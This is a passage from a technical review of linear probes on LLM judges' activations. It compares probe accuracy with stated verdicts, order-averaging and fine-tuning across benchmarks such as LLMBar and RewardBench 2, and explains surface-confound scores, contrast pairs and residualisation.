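| Qwen3-8B | **0.344** / 0.321 | 0.298 / **0.353** | 0.427 / **0.439** |
| Qwen3.5-9B | **0.364** / 0.306 | 0.324 / **0.375** | **0.443** / 0.419 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | **0.346** / 0.185 | **0.248** / 0.168 | **0.322** / 0.255 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | **0.379** / 0.241 | **0.237** / 0.165 | **0.393** / 0.239 |
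| Gemma-3-4B | **0.331** / 0.193 | **0.237** / 0.182 | **0.321** / 0.242 |

The probe does better in 12 of the 18 comparisons, and the six where it does worse all involve Qwen models. Some of the differences are too small to mean much. For Qwen3-8B, the probe scores 0.344 against 0.321 in the first column, but the standard deviations across groups of queries were 0.097 and 0.073.

The losses show that a probe can miss information that the model uses. Each probe used only one layer and could only compute a weighted sum. The model can combine information in more complicated ways before it answers.

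The probes may have won simply because some of the judges graded too generously. The human assessors gave the top grade to 5.7% of the passages, while Aya gave it to 37.0% of the passages for which it produced a usable grade. Llama and Gemma were also too generous. Qwen2.5-7B's grades were much closer to the human distribution, and its stated judgments beat the probe every time.

A probe learns from its labels how often people consider a passage relevant, so it automatically corrects for a model that accepts too many passages. A stricter cut-off might achieve part of the same correction. If only Aya's top grade counted as relevant, Aya would accept 37% of the passages, close to the 32% that people graded 1 or higher. Part of the probe's advantage for such models may therefore come from a better cut-off rather than from information hidden in the activations.

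### What the labels contribute

The same difficulty affects every comparison between a probe trained on hundreds or thousands of human labels and a judge that has only its prompt. The labels could teach the probe where the judge's activations contain useful information, but they could also teach it what these particular raters like.

On LLMBar, a probe could learn to reverse the judge's verdict. That alone wouldn't explain the result, since reversing every order-averaged verdict would give an average accuracy of only 0.544. The probes' many adjustable parameters can't alone explain it either, because accuracy on new examples fell to 0.507 when Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the surface features and shuffled the labels.

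The comparison is fairer if the judge gets the same labels as the probe. Mukherjee and Sitaram did this with 256 labels, across four judges and three benchmarks. The stated verdict averaged 0.550, the layer-readout probe 0.634 and a judge fine-tuned with LoRA 0.724, so the probe improved on the stated verdict by about half as much as fine-tuning did.

In another of their experiments, the probe instead outperformed fine-tuning. Fully fine-tuning Mistral-Small-24B on 3,349 labels lowered its accuracy on new examples from 0.700 to 0.659, while a probe trained on the same labels reached 0.753. The fine-tuning used default settings, and most of the drop was on safety questions. Given this result and those of Maiya and colleagues, it is unclear which method makes better use of a given set of labels. The probe takes much less compute to train, with 41 adjustable parameters in this experiment against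 23.6 billion for full fine-tuning, and it leaves the judge unchanged.

The label-free probes are the best evidence that labels don't account for the whole gap, because they beat the stated verdict without learning from any human decisions. But they depend on the better choice being the main difference between the two versions of each prompt. If something else varies more, the probes will detect that instead.

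### Agreement with raters

Gekhman and colleagues could check answers against known facts, but for most of the judging benchmarks, accuracy means agreement with human raters, who often disagree with one another. On MT-Bench, Mukherjee and Sitaram's residual-stream probe matched the human label 75.6% of the time, although two human raters agreed only 64.6% of the time.

This doesn't mean the probe judged answers better than people did. Suppose that on every question, 77% of raters prefer one answer and 23% prefer the other. Two randomly chosen raters will agree with probability 0.77² + 0.23², or about 0.65. A probe that always predicts the majority's choice will match a single rater 77% of the time. It can therefore agree with raters more often than they agree with each other just by learning what most of them prefer.

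Most raters may themselves favor surface features. If they tend to choose longer answers regardless of quality, a probe that learns to do the same will agree with their labels more often while judging quality less accurately.

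## When looking inside helps and when it does not

A probe needs labelled examples and access to the judge's activations, so it helps to know beforehand whether the probe is likely to beat the stated verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram propose a test for this that uses only the labels and the lengths of the answers.

### Predicting the gain from answer length

The test produces the surface-confound score. An evaluator splits a sample of labelled answer pairs into, say, five parts, fits a classifier on four of them using only the answers' lengths, and tests it on the fifth. The evaluator repeats this until every part has served as the test set, then averages the accuracies to get the score. If the shorter answer is better in 80 of 100 pairs, the classifier learns to pick the shorter one and scores about 0.80. If length has no relation to the label, it scores about 0.50.

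The score is 0.96 on RewardBench 2, 0.80 on the adversarial part of LLMBar, 0.77 on the easy part of RewardBench, 0.62 on MT-Bench, 0.59 on Chatbot Arena, 0.52 on JudgeBench, 0.51 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.49 on HH-RLHF. Ranking the benchmarks by the layer-readout probe's gain over the stated verdict gives almost the same order, except that RewardBench 2 and LLMBar swap first and second place, and PKU-SafeRLHF rises from seventh to fifth, ahead of Chatbot Arena and JudgeBench.

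Spearman's rank correlation summarises the match. With n benchmarks and a difference d between each benchmark's two positions, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 8) / (8 × 63) = 0.90

If the two orders were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation this strong about 0.5% of the time. Based on this result, Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest as a rule of thumb that a probe is worth training only when the score is above about 0.75, and that the evaluator should otherwise use the order-averaged verdict.

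### How far to trust the rule

The correlation is still 0.90 after adjusting for the judges' accuracy on each benchmark, and it stays between 0.86 and 0.96 when any one benchmark is left out. Scores from one run also predict the gains in a second run, with a correlation of 0.95. However, the second run used the same eight benchmarks, so it can't show that the rule would work on other benchmarks.

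The two highest scores come from LLMBar and RewardBench 2, which Mukherjee and Sitaram say were both built so that length predicts the label. That is a fair description of LLMBar, whose creators wanted the worse answer to look better, but it is less obviously true of RewardBench 2. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes telling a model to make subtle factual errors, and having a model answer a slightly altered prompt so that its answer misses the point of the original. Neither method requires a difference in length, so the score of 0.96 may be an accident of how the creators generated the answers.

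The rank correlation among the other six benchmarks is 0.83. Chance would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 6% of the time. The probe's gains over order-averaging on those six are also small.

The cut-off of 0.75 is even less precise. No benchmark scored between 0.62 and 0.77, so any value in that range would fit the data equally well. The probe's advantage over order-averaging is also similar for the benchmarks on either side of that gap, at 0.053 on the easy part of RewardBench and 0.042 on MT-Bench. With 256 labels, the measured score has a standard error of 0.027 when the true score is 0.75, so one sample could easily give 0.70 and another 0.80.

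The score would be 0.80 whether the shorter answer were better in 80% of pairs or the longer one were. A judge that prefers long answers would do badly in the first case and well in the second, where a probe would have much less to correct. Because the score describes the dataset, the evaluator still has to find out which way the judge leans.

A high score can also predict a large gain because the probe learns to use length. On RewardBench 2, the length-only classifier is more accurate than either probe (0.96, against 0.840 and 0.907). When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of nine surface features on this dataset, the probe's remaining signal scored only 0.086 above shuffled labels. Those features predict the label 98% of the time, so removing them also removes nearly everything else that separates the answers. This dataset therefore can't show how much of the gain came from better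 judgment.

Label noise may explain the low end of the scale. If raters disagree more or less at random, neither length nor a probe can predict their labels, so the score and the gain will both be low. *JudgeBreak*, a benchmark of 95 evaluation settings, supports this explanation. Probes on Qwen3-32B averaged 78.1% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model (a model trained to output a score directly) or a GPT-5.4 judge without special prompting. The advantage was largest where the outside judges failed most. On creative writing rated by experts, the probes reached 96%, while reward models scored 11% to 15% because they consistently scored the worse text higher. But where annotators disagreed about quality, every method stayed near chance, with none above 57% on creativity ratings from Chatbot Arena.

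*JudgeBreak* compares one model's probes with other models' verdicts, so it doesn't measure the gap between a model's internal states and its own verdicts. It does suggest two conditions for a large gain, both unrelated to length: the existing judge is often wrong, and the raters agree enough for a probe to learn from them.

The surface-confound score needs the same labelled sample as the probe, so it doesn't reduce the labelling required. An evaluator who can already read the activations could use that sample to compare the probe with the order-averaged verdict directly, instead of relying on the score as a rule of thumb. The score is more useful to someone who has the labels but hasn't yet set up access to the activations.

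### Where the probe added nothing

The rule correctly advises against a probe on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, the two benchmarks where the layer-readout probe did worse than order-averaging.

Mukherjee and Sitaram expected no advantage from the activations when a judge scores one answer at a time against a rubric, because there is no second answer to be longer or to come first. They tested this on two sets of answers in Indian languages, Samiksha (health advice) and Pariksha (health, finance and everyday life), with 80 human scores from each. The table shows the average correlation with the human scores.

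| Source of the score | Samiksha, 50 judges | Pariksha, 44 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Stated score | −0.006 | 0.013 |
| Best single layer | −0.005 | 0.003 |
| Probe | 0.017 | −0.053 |

The probe has no advantage, but every correlation in the table is near zero. If the stated scores had correlated well with the human ones and the probe had done no better, the result would show that the output stage was losing little information. Here, the judges may have had no useful information about these answers, or the test may have been too weak to detect it, since the standard error for a single judge with 80 items is about 0.11.

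On Pariksha, at least, there was a signal to detect. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) used far more of the data and five mostly larger judges, and reported average correlations with human raters of 0.21 to 0.42, depending on the criterion. On the health set, the average correlation across 14 judges was only 0.09. The null result is therefore weak evidence about rubric scoring in general. A better test would use judges whose stated scores clearly track the human ones.

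### Gains in single-answer scoring

Two other groups did find gains when judges scored one answer at a time. *Beyond the Surface* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces LAGER, a method that changes how the score is calculated in two ways.

The first change uses the probabilities of all the possible scores instead of only the most likely one. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 10% chance of a 3, 50% of a 4 and 40% of a 5, and another answer 40%, 50% and 10%. Its stated score is 4 both times, but the averages are 4.3 and 3.7. The second change brings in the earlier layers. LAGER takes a readout at every layer, as Mukherjee and Sitaram's layer-readout probe does, and keeps the logits of the score tokens, which are the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. It then combines them:

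- z(s) = Σ wₗ zₗ(s), where zₗ(s) is the logit of score s at layer l and wₗ is that layer's weight
- P(s) = exp(z(s)) / Σ exp(z(s′)), where the sum runs over all possible scores s′
- final score = Σ s · P(s)

The weights can all be equal, or the experimenter can fit them once for each judge on a small labelled set and reuse them on other benchmarks.

Lai and colleagues tested six open models on three benchmarks with human ratings from 1 to 5. Averaged over the six models, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.43 for the stated score, 0.45 for the probability-weighted average of the possible scores, and 0.50 for LAGER with fitted weights. So about a third of the improvement came from output probabilities alone, which some commercial models also provide. On GPT-4o-mini, the weighted average raised the correlation from 0.520 to 0.547.

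The earlier layers helped only when combined with the weighted average. For InternLM3-8B on one benchmark, the stated score had a correlation of 0.423, the weighted average 0.515 and full LAGER 0.545. Combining the layers but then taking the single most likely score gave 0.373, lower than the stated score. LAGER was also usually less accurate when the judge wrote out its reasoning first. Lai and colleagues suspect that reasoning makes judges overconfident, which would leave less information in the probabilities.

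*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, by Girrbach and colleagues, examines why stated scores lose information. Twelve judges scored the same answers ten times each, with some randomness in the output. The most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time, and others did so only 40% to 50% of the time. The scores also bunched near the top of the scale. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B scored GPT-4's preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both answers the same score in 42.5%.

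They then compared ordinary ten-point scores with probability-weighted scores and linear probes on ten sets of answer pairs, breaking ties in the ordinary scores at random. Phi-4's average accuracy rose from 0.74 with ordinary scores to 0.80 with weighted scores, and to 0.79 or 0.80 with a probe, depending on the probe's training data. Weighted scores lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 0.74 to 0.64, while a probe raised it to 0.78, so that model's activations were a better guide to answer quality than its output probabilities.

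The probes did worse than the judge's ordinary scores at reproducing human and GPT-4 ratings of single answers. Phi-4's ordinary scores had an average correlation of 0.59 with those ratings, compared with 0.46 or 0.47 for its probes. This may be because the researchers trained the probes to separate good answers from bad ones, which pushes their outputs towards the two ends of the scale. Such a probe can rank two answers correctly and still match five-point ratings poorly.

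One of their results conflicts with the null result on JudgeBench. Their probes on Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B reached 0.88 to 0.90 there, while Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes averaged about 0.54. Strangely, the same Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B probes did worse than ordinary scores on RewardBench, an easier benchmark (0.74 to 0.76, against 0.82 and 0.83). The JudgeBench figure needs replication before anyone relies on it.

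### Errors at the output stage

Mukherjee and Sitaram propose that an internal readout helps when the error enters at the output stage, where the model turns its internal state into a verdict. They therefore don't regard LAGER's gains as a contradiction. Errors at this stage could include a preference for long answers and badly calibrated score probabilities. The surface-confound score detects only the preference for long answers.

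This fits Girrbach and colleagues' result for Qwen3-14B. But rubric scoring was originally expected to show no gain because a single answer offers no length or position cue to compare, and LAGER shows that this reason was too narrow. The broader explanation covers LAGER by adding a second kind of error after the fact. Testing it requires a way to detect that second kind in advance, as the surface-confound score tries to do for the first. The share of tied scores would be an obvious measure to try.

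*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence about the output stage. In one example, Gemma-3-12B reads two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. It rates their similarity at 3 out of 5, but answers "No" when the prompt asks for a yes-or-no label. The inconsistency is mild because 3 is the middle of the scale, but the model and the descriptions are the same both times.

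The researchers traced which connections between the model's components affect its rating and which affect its yes-or-no label. They call the connections that matter in both formats the latent evaluator, and those that matter in only one format task formatters. In a test on grammatical sentences, they analysed 17 of Gemma's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Three mattered in both formats, nine only for ratings and five only for labels.

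They then copied the shared components' activations from a prompt that deserved the top rating into a prompt whose answer would normally be "No". If those components carry the judgment, the answer should change to "Yes". For Qwen2.5-7B, the answer changed in at least 99% of cases on three tasks: sentence similarity, answer preference, and whether one sentence follows from another. The other models were much less consistent. Across all 24 combinations of model and task, the answer changed in more than 90% of cases for six combinations and in less than 50% for sixteen.

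Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the task formatters, which in some models may not respond to activations copied from another format. They acknowledge that the activity of the shared components might depend on the format, in which case there would be no single judgment to transfer. The evidence that a model makes one evaluation and passes it to separate output branches is therefore strong for Qwen2.5-7B and mixed for the other models.

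Researchers also read a rating from a single direction in the shared components, without training on human labels. On small preference datasets, this rating did better than the stated one in four of the five models. On Yelp reviews, where the judge's five-point scale matches the site's five stars, the probability-weighted average of the output did better than the internal rating. The internal rating helped most where the output format was poorly suited to the task.

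### Cheaper and stronger remedies

Repeated sampling is the simplest alternative to a probe, but it can't correct a consistent bias. If a judge picks the wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority of five independent samples will be wrong 68% of the time. An instruction to ignore length and position at least targets the bias, and the original MT-Bench prompt, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces, already includes one.

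In Mukherjee and Sitaram's comparison of these remedies, the probe's higher average accuracy came entirely from LLMBar and RewardBench 2, where it was 0.17 to 0.21 more accurate than sampling, order-averaging and the instruction. On JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena, it was 0.01 to 0.05 less accurate than those three methods. For datasets like these last two, an evaluator would do better to change the prompt or average the two orders, neither of which requires access to the activations.

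Fine-tuning is a stronger competitor. LoRA's average lead over the probe with 256 labels hides large differences between the three benchmarks:

| Method | LLMBar | JudgeBench | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated verdict | 0.437 | 0.547 | 0.667 |
| Layer-readout probe | 0.774 | 0.537 | 0.592 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.881 | 0.537 | 0.753 |

On LLMBar, the probe achieves about three quarters of LoRA's improvement. On JudgeBench, neither method helps. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the most informative case, the low surface-confound score of 0.51 correctly predicts that the probe won't help. The probe loses 0.075, but LoRA gains 0.086 from the same labels. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the verdict can't be improved, because the judge may be making mistakes unrelated to length.

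Full fine-tuning did worse than the probe on Mistral-Small-24B, and much of the training went into teaching the judge to reply in the expected format. The share of replies a program could read rose from 0.3% to 100%. On RewardBench 2, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 0.787 to 0.818, while the probe reached 0.893. On PKU-SafeRLHF, fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 0.716 to 0.569, while the probe scored 0.707. Without the safety questions, fine-tuning improved on the original judge by 0.025, and the probe improved on it by 0.091.

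LoRA's gain on PKU-SafeRLHF, with only 256 labels, suggests that fine-tuning doesn't necessarily cause the loss on safety questions, and better-tuned training settings might avoid it. For someone who can retrain the judge and check the result, LoRA has the better record in these experiments. The probe is the safer choice when the judge must stay unchanged.

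## Building the probe

An experimenter can build a probe on a judge in seven steps. Steps 4 to 7 follow the central part of an algorithm by Mukherjee and Sitaram, which also checks the surface-confound score at the start and passes doubtful verdicts to a person at the end.

1. Obtain a judge with readable activations. In practice, this means an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run.
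2. Collect human labels for a sample of the comparisons the probe will have to judge, and decide how many to pay for.
3. Choose which token position to read and which layers.
4. Run the judge on every comparison twice, once with each answer first, and save the activations.
5. Turn the activations into features, the numbers that the probe takes as input. The algorithm offers one verdict readout per layer or a 48-number compression of the residual stream.
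6. Fit a logistic regression to the labels, with a penalty on large weights.
7. Cross-validate the probe in five parts, by the same procedure as for the surface-confound score.

### Access and labels

An outside user of a closed model can't get the activations needed for a probe, because the provider returns only text and perhaps some token probabilities. The provider could build one. All 64 models in Mukherjee and Sitaram's study are open-weight, and the largest has 405 billion parameters. Someone with a closed judge could show the same comparisons to an open model and probe that one, but this would give a second judge's opinion and reveal nothing about the closed judge's activations.

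The open model can be one that has only learned to predict text. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) found in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* that preferred and rejected answers already produce different average activations in such models. On standard preference datasets, later training on instructions and preferences moved the two averages up to 40% further apart. On PRISM, which records the preferences of people from many cultural backgrounds, the same kind of training brought them closer together. The untuned model may therefore be better to probe for raters with unusual tastes, although the distance between averages is only a rough guide to a probe's accuracy.

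Mukherjee and Sitaram used 256 labels when they compared probes with simpler remedies and with LoRA. Five-fold cross-validation leaves about 205 of those for each fit and 51 for each test. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) used probes to detect environmental, social and governance content in text. With 100 labels, the probe matched the accuracy of the model's own answer in eight of twelve combinations of model and topic, and with 250 it matched it in eleven. Ranking two answers is probably harder than detecting a topic. Galatolo and Beloucif used 500 labelled pairs for their preference probes, and Maiya and colleagues used 5,000.

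In pairwise data, the experimenter can balance the labels by randomly choosing which answer comes first. When a judge scores one answer at a time, the bad answers may be rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) studied this problem in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, using spam emails and dishonest answers. With one to ten positive examples, they compared training on an equal number of negatives with training on hundreds or thousands. For the five best types of probe, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. The benefit almost disappeared with 50 to 150 positives.

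Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra spam examples. Doubling the spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling them with real ones, but multiplying them by ten or twenty made the probes worse. They suspect that the probes began to learn the style of the generated text.

### Which token and which layer

Probes usually read activations at the last token. Mukherjee and Sitaram use the position from which the model predicts its verdict, and *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* uses the equivalent position for a rating.

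Small changes in token position seem to matter little. Galatolo and Beloucif got similar results from the last token, the average over the answer's tokens and the maximum over them. Averaging over the prompt as well made preferred and rejected answers indistinguishable. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compared three tokens at the boundary between the user's message and the model's reply. In the middle and later layers, probes fitted at different positions pointed in nearly the same direction. Averaging over the text of the task gave visibly worse results on Gemma-3-27B.

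For a model with L layers, Galatolo and Beloucif recommend layers L/2 to 2L/3, or layers 20 to 26 of a 40-layer judge. Maiya and colleagues tried every layer of several Gemma and Llama models. The accuracy of their labelled probes rose smoothly and levelled off 40% to 50% of the way through the model. They used the last layer because it did as well as any other and is the easiest to extract with common software.

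Another option, described in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), is to rank combinations of layers and token-pooling methods by their cross-validated performance and use the best one. Its score will be too high, because it came first partly by chance. Suppose that probes on all 40 layers have a true accuracy of 0.60, and that the experimenter measures each on 256 comparisons, with a standard error of about 0.03. If the errors were independent, the best of the 40 would score about 0.67 on average. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller.

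*Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that the choice of layer was not fully separated from the test data, so it presents its results as evidence that the information is present, not as an unbiased estimate of accuracy. The remedy is to choose both the layer and the strength of the penalty by a second cross-validation within the four training parts, and to use the fifth part only for the final test.

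### Two sets of features

The first set of features is the layer readouts, made by applying the model's output head to the residual stream at each layer. Each readout is the log-odds of one verdict against the other, so a 40-layer judge yields 40 features.

The experimenter has to express both readouts as preferences for the same answer before averaging the two runs. In the earlier order-averaging example, the log-odds in favour of A are 1.39 and −0.20. Their average, 0.59, is the full strength of the judge's preference for A, which averaging the probabilities would understate.

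On the adversarial part of LLMBar, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the untrained readout was wrong at every depth. A trained probe can still do well because it can use the difference between layers. Suppose one comparison has readouts of 0.5 at layer 20 and 1.5 at layer 38, while another has 1.5 and 0.5. Both layers favour answer A in both comparisons. A probe with weights of −1 and +1 gives 1 for the first and −1 for the second, so it can pick A in one and B in the other.

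The second set applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the residual stream itself. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Keeping the first 48 directions reduces a vector of 5,120 numbers to 48. PCA doesn't use the labels, so the directions can't be fitted to them.

The residual stream can reveal more than the layer readout because the output head measures it only along the direction that separates the two verdict tokens. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the output head uses only the first, and the second tracks which answer is correct. The layer readout discards the second number, but PCA keeps it if it varies enough to appear in the top components.

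The residual-stream probe was more accurate on seven of the eight benchmarks. Mukherjee and Sitaram explain that the residual stream strictly contains the layer-readout probe's features. That is true of the full stream at every layer, but compressing it to 48 directions may lose something useful. This may be why the compressed version did slightly worse on HH-RLHF.

### What the penalty does

The fitting step chooses the weights w that minimise

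(1/n) Σ −log P(correct label) + (λ/2) ‖w‖²

The first term is small when the probe gives high probabilities to the correct labels of its n training examples. The second is the L2 penalty, a form of regularisation that grows with the squares of the weights. The experimenter sets its strength, λ.

Once a probe classifies every training example correctly, which is easy with 5,120 weights, larger weights still improve the first term. Without the penalty, the weights would grow forever. The penalty also makes the probe less likely to use a direction that helps with only one or two examples, because the small gain is less than the added penalty. If λ is too large, all the probabilities stay close to 0.5 and the probe misses real patterns.

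*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) sets λ to 1/n, so the penalty weakens as the number of examples grows. For 205 examples, λ would be about 0.005. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept their software's default setting because they had too few positive examples to set any aside for tuning.

When the features are differences between two answers, swapping the answers should exactly reverse the probe's verdict. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to ensure this. Each pair enters the training data twice, once as preferred minus rejected with the label 1, and once as rejected minus preferred with the label 0. The best constant b is then zero. Both copies must stay in the same fold during cross-validation, or the probe will be tested on pairs it was trained on.

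### What the probe costs

Mukherjee and Sitaram list the costs of each method for Mistral-Small-24B:

| Method | Runs per comparison | Parameters to fit | Stored size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated verdict | 1 | 0 | none |
| Order-averaged verdict | 2 | 0 | none |
| Majority of five verdicts | 5 | 0 | none |
| Layer-readout probe | 2 | 41 | 164 bytes |
| Residual-stream probe | 2 | 49 | about 1 MB |
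| Full fine-tuning | 2 | 23.6 billion | 94 GB |

The 41 parameters are one weight for each of the 40 layers, plus a constant. The residual-stream probe has 48 weights and a constant, and the 48 directions take up nearly all of its storage.

Saving the full residual stream takes more space. At four bytes per number, 40 layers and two runs take about 1.6 MB per comparison, or 420 MB for 256 comparisons. This is manageable for a labelled sample, but an experimenter with millions of comparisons would want to save only the features. Human labels are likely to be the largest expense in a small project.

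### Contrast pairs

Maiya and colleagues build their features from contrast pairs, a term from Burns and colleagues for two versions of a prompt that end in opposite answers. For a comparison of two summaries, both versions present the summaries in the same order and might end with "Between Choice 1 and Choice 2, the more coherent summary is Choice", followed by "1" in one version and "2" in the other.

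Let φᵢ⁺ be the activation for comparison i after "Choice 1", and φᵢ⁻ the activation after "Choice 2". Let μ⁺ and μ⁻ be the averages of these activations over all comparisons. The feature vector is

dᵢ = (φᵢ⁺ − μ⁺) − (φᵢ⁻ − μ⁻)

Taking the difference removes what the two versions share, such as the topic of the summaries. Subtracting the averages removes what always differs between them, such as the word "1" in place of "2" and any constant lean towards one of the two choices. What remains should depend on whether the completed sentence is right.

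With labels, the probe is a logistic regression without a constant:

P(Choice 1 is better) = sigmoid(w·dᵢ)

The table works through four invented comparisons with two-number activations. The averages are μ⁺ = (4, 5) and μ⁻ = (3, 2).

| Better choice | Longer choice | φ⁺ | φ⁻ | φ⁺ − μ⁺ | φ⁻ − μ⁻ | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (7, 5) | (4, 1) | (3, 0) | (1, −1) | (2, 1) |
| 1 | 2 | (4, 4) | (1, 2) | (0, −1) | (−2, 0) | (2, −1) |
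| 2 | 1 | (4, 6) | (5, 2) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (−2, 1) |
| 2 | 2 | (1, 5) | (2, 3) | (−3, 0) | (−1, 1) | (−2, −1) |

The raw activations have no obvious pattern. In the last column, the first number is positive when Choice 1 is better, and the second is positive when Choice 1 is longer. Logistic regression with λ = 0.1 gives w = (1.32, 0), so the probe does not use length and assigns each correct choice a probability of 0.93.

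Each comparison needs two runs, as with swapped orders. But the two prompts differ only in the last token, so software that reuses work from the first run can complete the second with almost no extra computation.

### Doing without labels

Maiya and colleagues' label-free probe uses the first principal component of the vectors d, which is the direction v of length 1 that maximises Σ (v·dᵢ)². In the example, this sum is 16 for v = (1, 0), 4 for v = (0, 1), and in between for every other direction. The first component is therefore (1, 0), the same direction that logistic regression found with labels.

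A direction and its opposite, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), fit equally well, but choosing the wrong one reverses every answer the probe gives. A few labels are enough to choose between them. If a probe is right 70% of the time with the correct sign, a majority vote over 11 labelled comparisons will pick that sign about 92% of the time.

The method assumes that correctness is the most prominent difference left after the subtraction. Maiya and colleagues state this assumption, and their layer sweep suggests that it fails in early layers. The F1 score of the label-free probes stayed near 0.5 in those layers, then jumped to about 0.8 at one layer. Within a model family, the jump came earlier in larger models. Labelled probes improved gradually over the same layers, so the information was probably present before it became the largest difference. Choosing a layer is therefore riskier without labels.

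### When a bias is more prominent

Suppose the judge's activations respond three times as strongly to length. The four vectors become (2, 3), (2, −3), (−2, 3) and (−2, −3). The sum of squares is still 16 for the first number but is now 36 for the second. The label-free probe therefore picks either the longer choice every time or the shorter choice every time, and gets two of the four comparisons right. The labelled probe's weights don't change, and it still gets all four right.

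In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed that this happens in real models. They used contrast pairs to classify film reviews as positive or negative with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In one experiment, they randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. The label-free PCA probe then separated the prompts by the added word and did no better than chance on the reviews. Both versions of a contrast pair contained the same word, so its effect should have cancelled. Evidently, the activations aren't the simple sums of separate features that the method's derivation assumes.

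A more realistic experiment gave Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, a random opinion of each review. The label-free probes predicted Alice's opinion but failed to classify the review itself. In T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, the effect was equally clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that the consistency requirement used by Burns and colleagues can't single out truth. That method trains a probe to give probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ to the two versions of a question by minimising

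(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they contain the word "Banana", a probe can output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when a question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms are then zero, the lowest possible value. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, which is why the experiments matter. It also doesn't cover PCA, but the two methods made similar predictions in practice.

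For a judge, a note about which answer most reviewers preferred plays the role of Alice's opinion. Xu and colleagues found that notes about reviewers could shift a score by more than a point, so a label-free probe might well learn to detect which answer the note favors. The probe could also learn to detect length, agreement with the user or a familiar writing style, since each can distinguish one choice from the other.

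In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) measured how much the type of cue matters. They gave Llama 3.1 8B correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems and attached a cue to one solution at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt said that a character agreed with that solution. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the cue was extra punctuation, and within 2 points when it was a change of tense. The methods included prompting as well as probes, so reading the model's output instead of its activations doesn't avoid the problem. Combining many label-free probes helped on some datasets, but not reliably.

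*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a correction that sorts the contrast pairs into groups with similar activations and subtracts each group's own averages. In the example with exaggerated length, one group would contain the comparisons where Choice 1 is longer, and the other those where Choice 2 is longer. The groups' average difference vectors are (0, 3) and (0, −3). Subtracting them leaves (2, 0) twice and (−2, 0) twice, so PCA finds correctness again. Canavan and colleagues tried the method in a smaller set of experiments, and it didn't change their conclusions.

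The correction works in the example because the longer choice is better half the time. If the shorter choice were always better, each group's average would contain the whole correctness signal, so subtracting the average would remove it. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the shorter answer is better in about 80% of pairs, subtracting the average of each length group would remove much of the signal along with the bias.

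## Checking that the probe measures correctness

Cross-validation shows how often a probe matches the human labels on new comparisons of the same kind, but not what the probe has detected. A probe can do well by detecting length if the shorter answer is usually better, or by detecting which answer the judge is about to choose if the judge is usually right. Neither probe would be measuring correctness, so the first would fail when the longer answer is better, and the second when the judge is wrong.

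### Removing surface features by regression

On the adversarial part of LLMBar, always preferring the shorter answer scores 0.799, which beats the layer-readout probe and comes close to the residual-stream probe. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested how much the probes depend on such cues by removing nine surface features from the activations and refitting the probes. The features cover length, position, formatting such as lists, headers and bold type, and simple text properties such as sentence length and digits.

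The technique is called residualisation. For each number in the activation, the experimenter fits a linear regression that predicts it from the surface features, then subtracts the prediction and gives the probe only what is left.

Suppose one activation number is 5, 1, −3 and −3 in four comparisons. Answer A is 200 words shorter than answer B in the first, 100 shorter in the second, 100 longer in the third and 200 longer in the fourth. In the regression, the number falls by 2 for every 100 words A gains relative to B, so the predictions are 4, 2, −2 and −4. Subtracting them from the original numbers leaves 1, −1, −1 and 1. If A is better in only the first and last comparisons, and a positive sign means A is better, the remainder has the right sign all four times, while the original number has the wrong sign twice.

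The table shows the average accuracy of the 50 judges' probes on LLMBar before and after this correction.

| Training data | Layer-readout probe | Residual-stream probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| Nine surface features removed | 0.610 | 0.686 |
| Nine surface features removed, labels shuffled | 0.500 | 0.507 |

The corrected readout beat its shuffled-label control for all 50 judges. On the four benchmarks where Mukherjee and Sitaram compared the two corrections, removing length alone gave results within 0.005 of those from removing all nine features, so length accounts for nearly all of the correction's effect.

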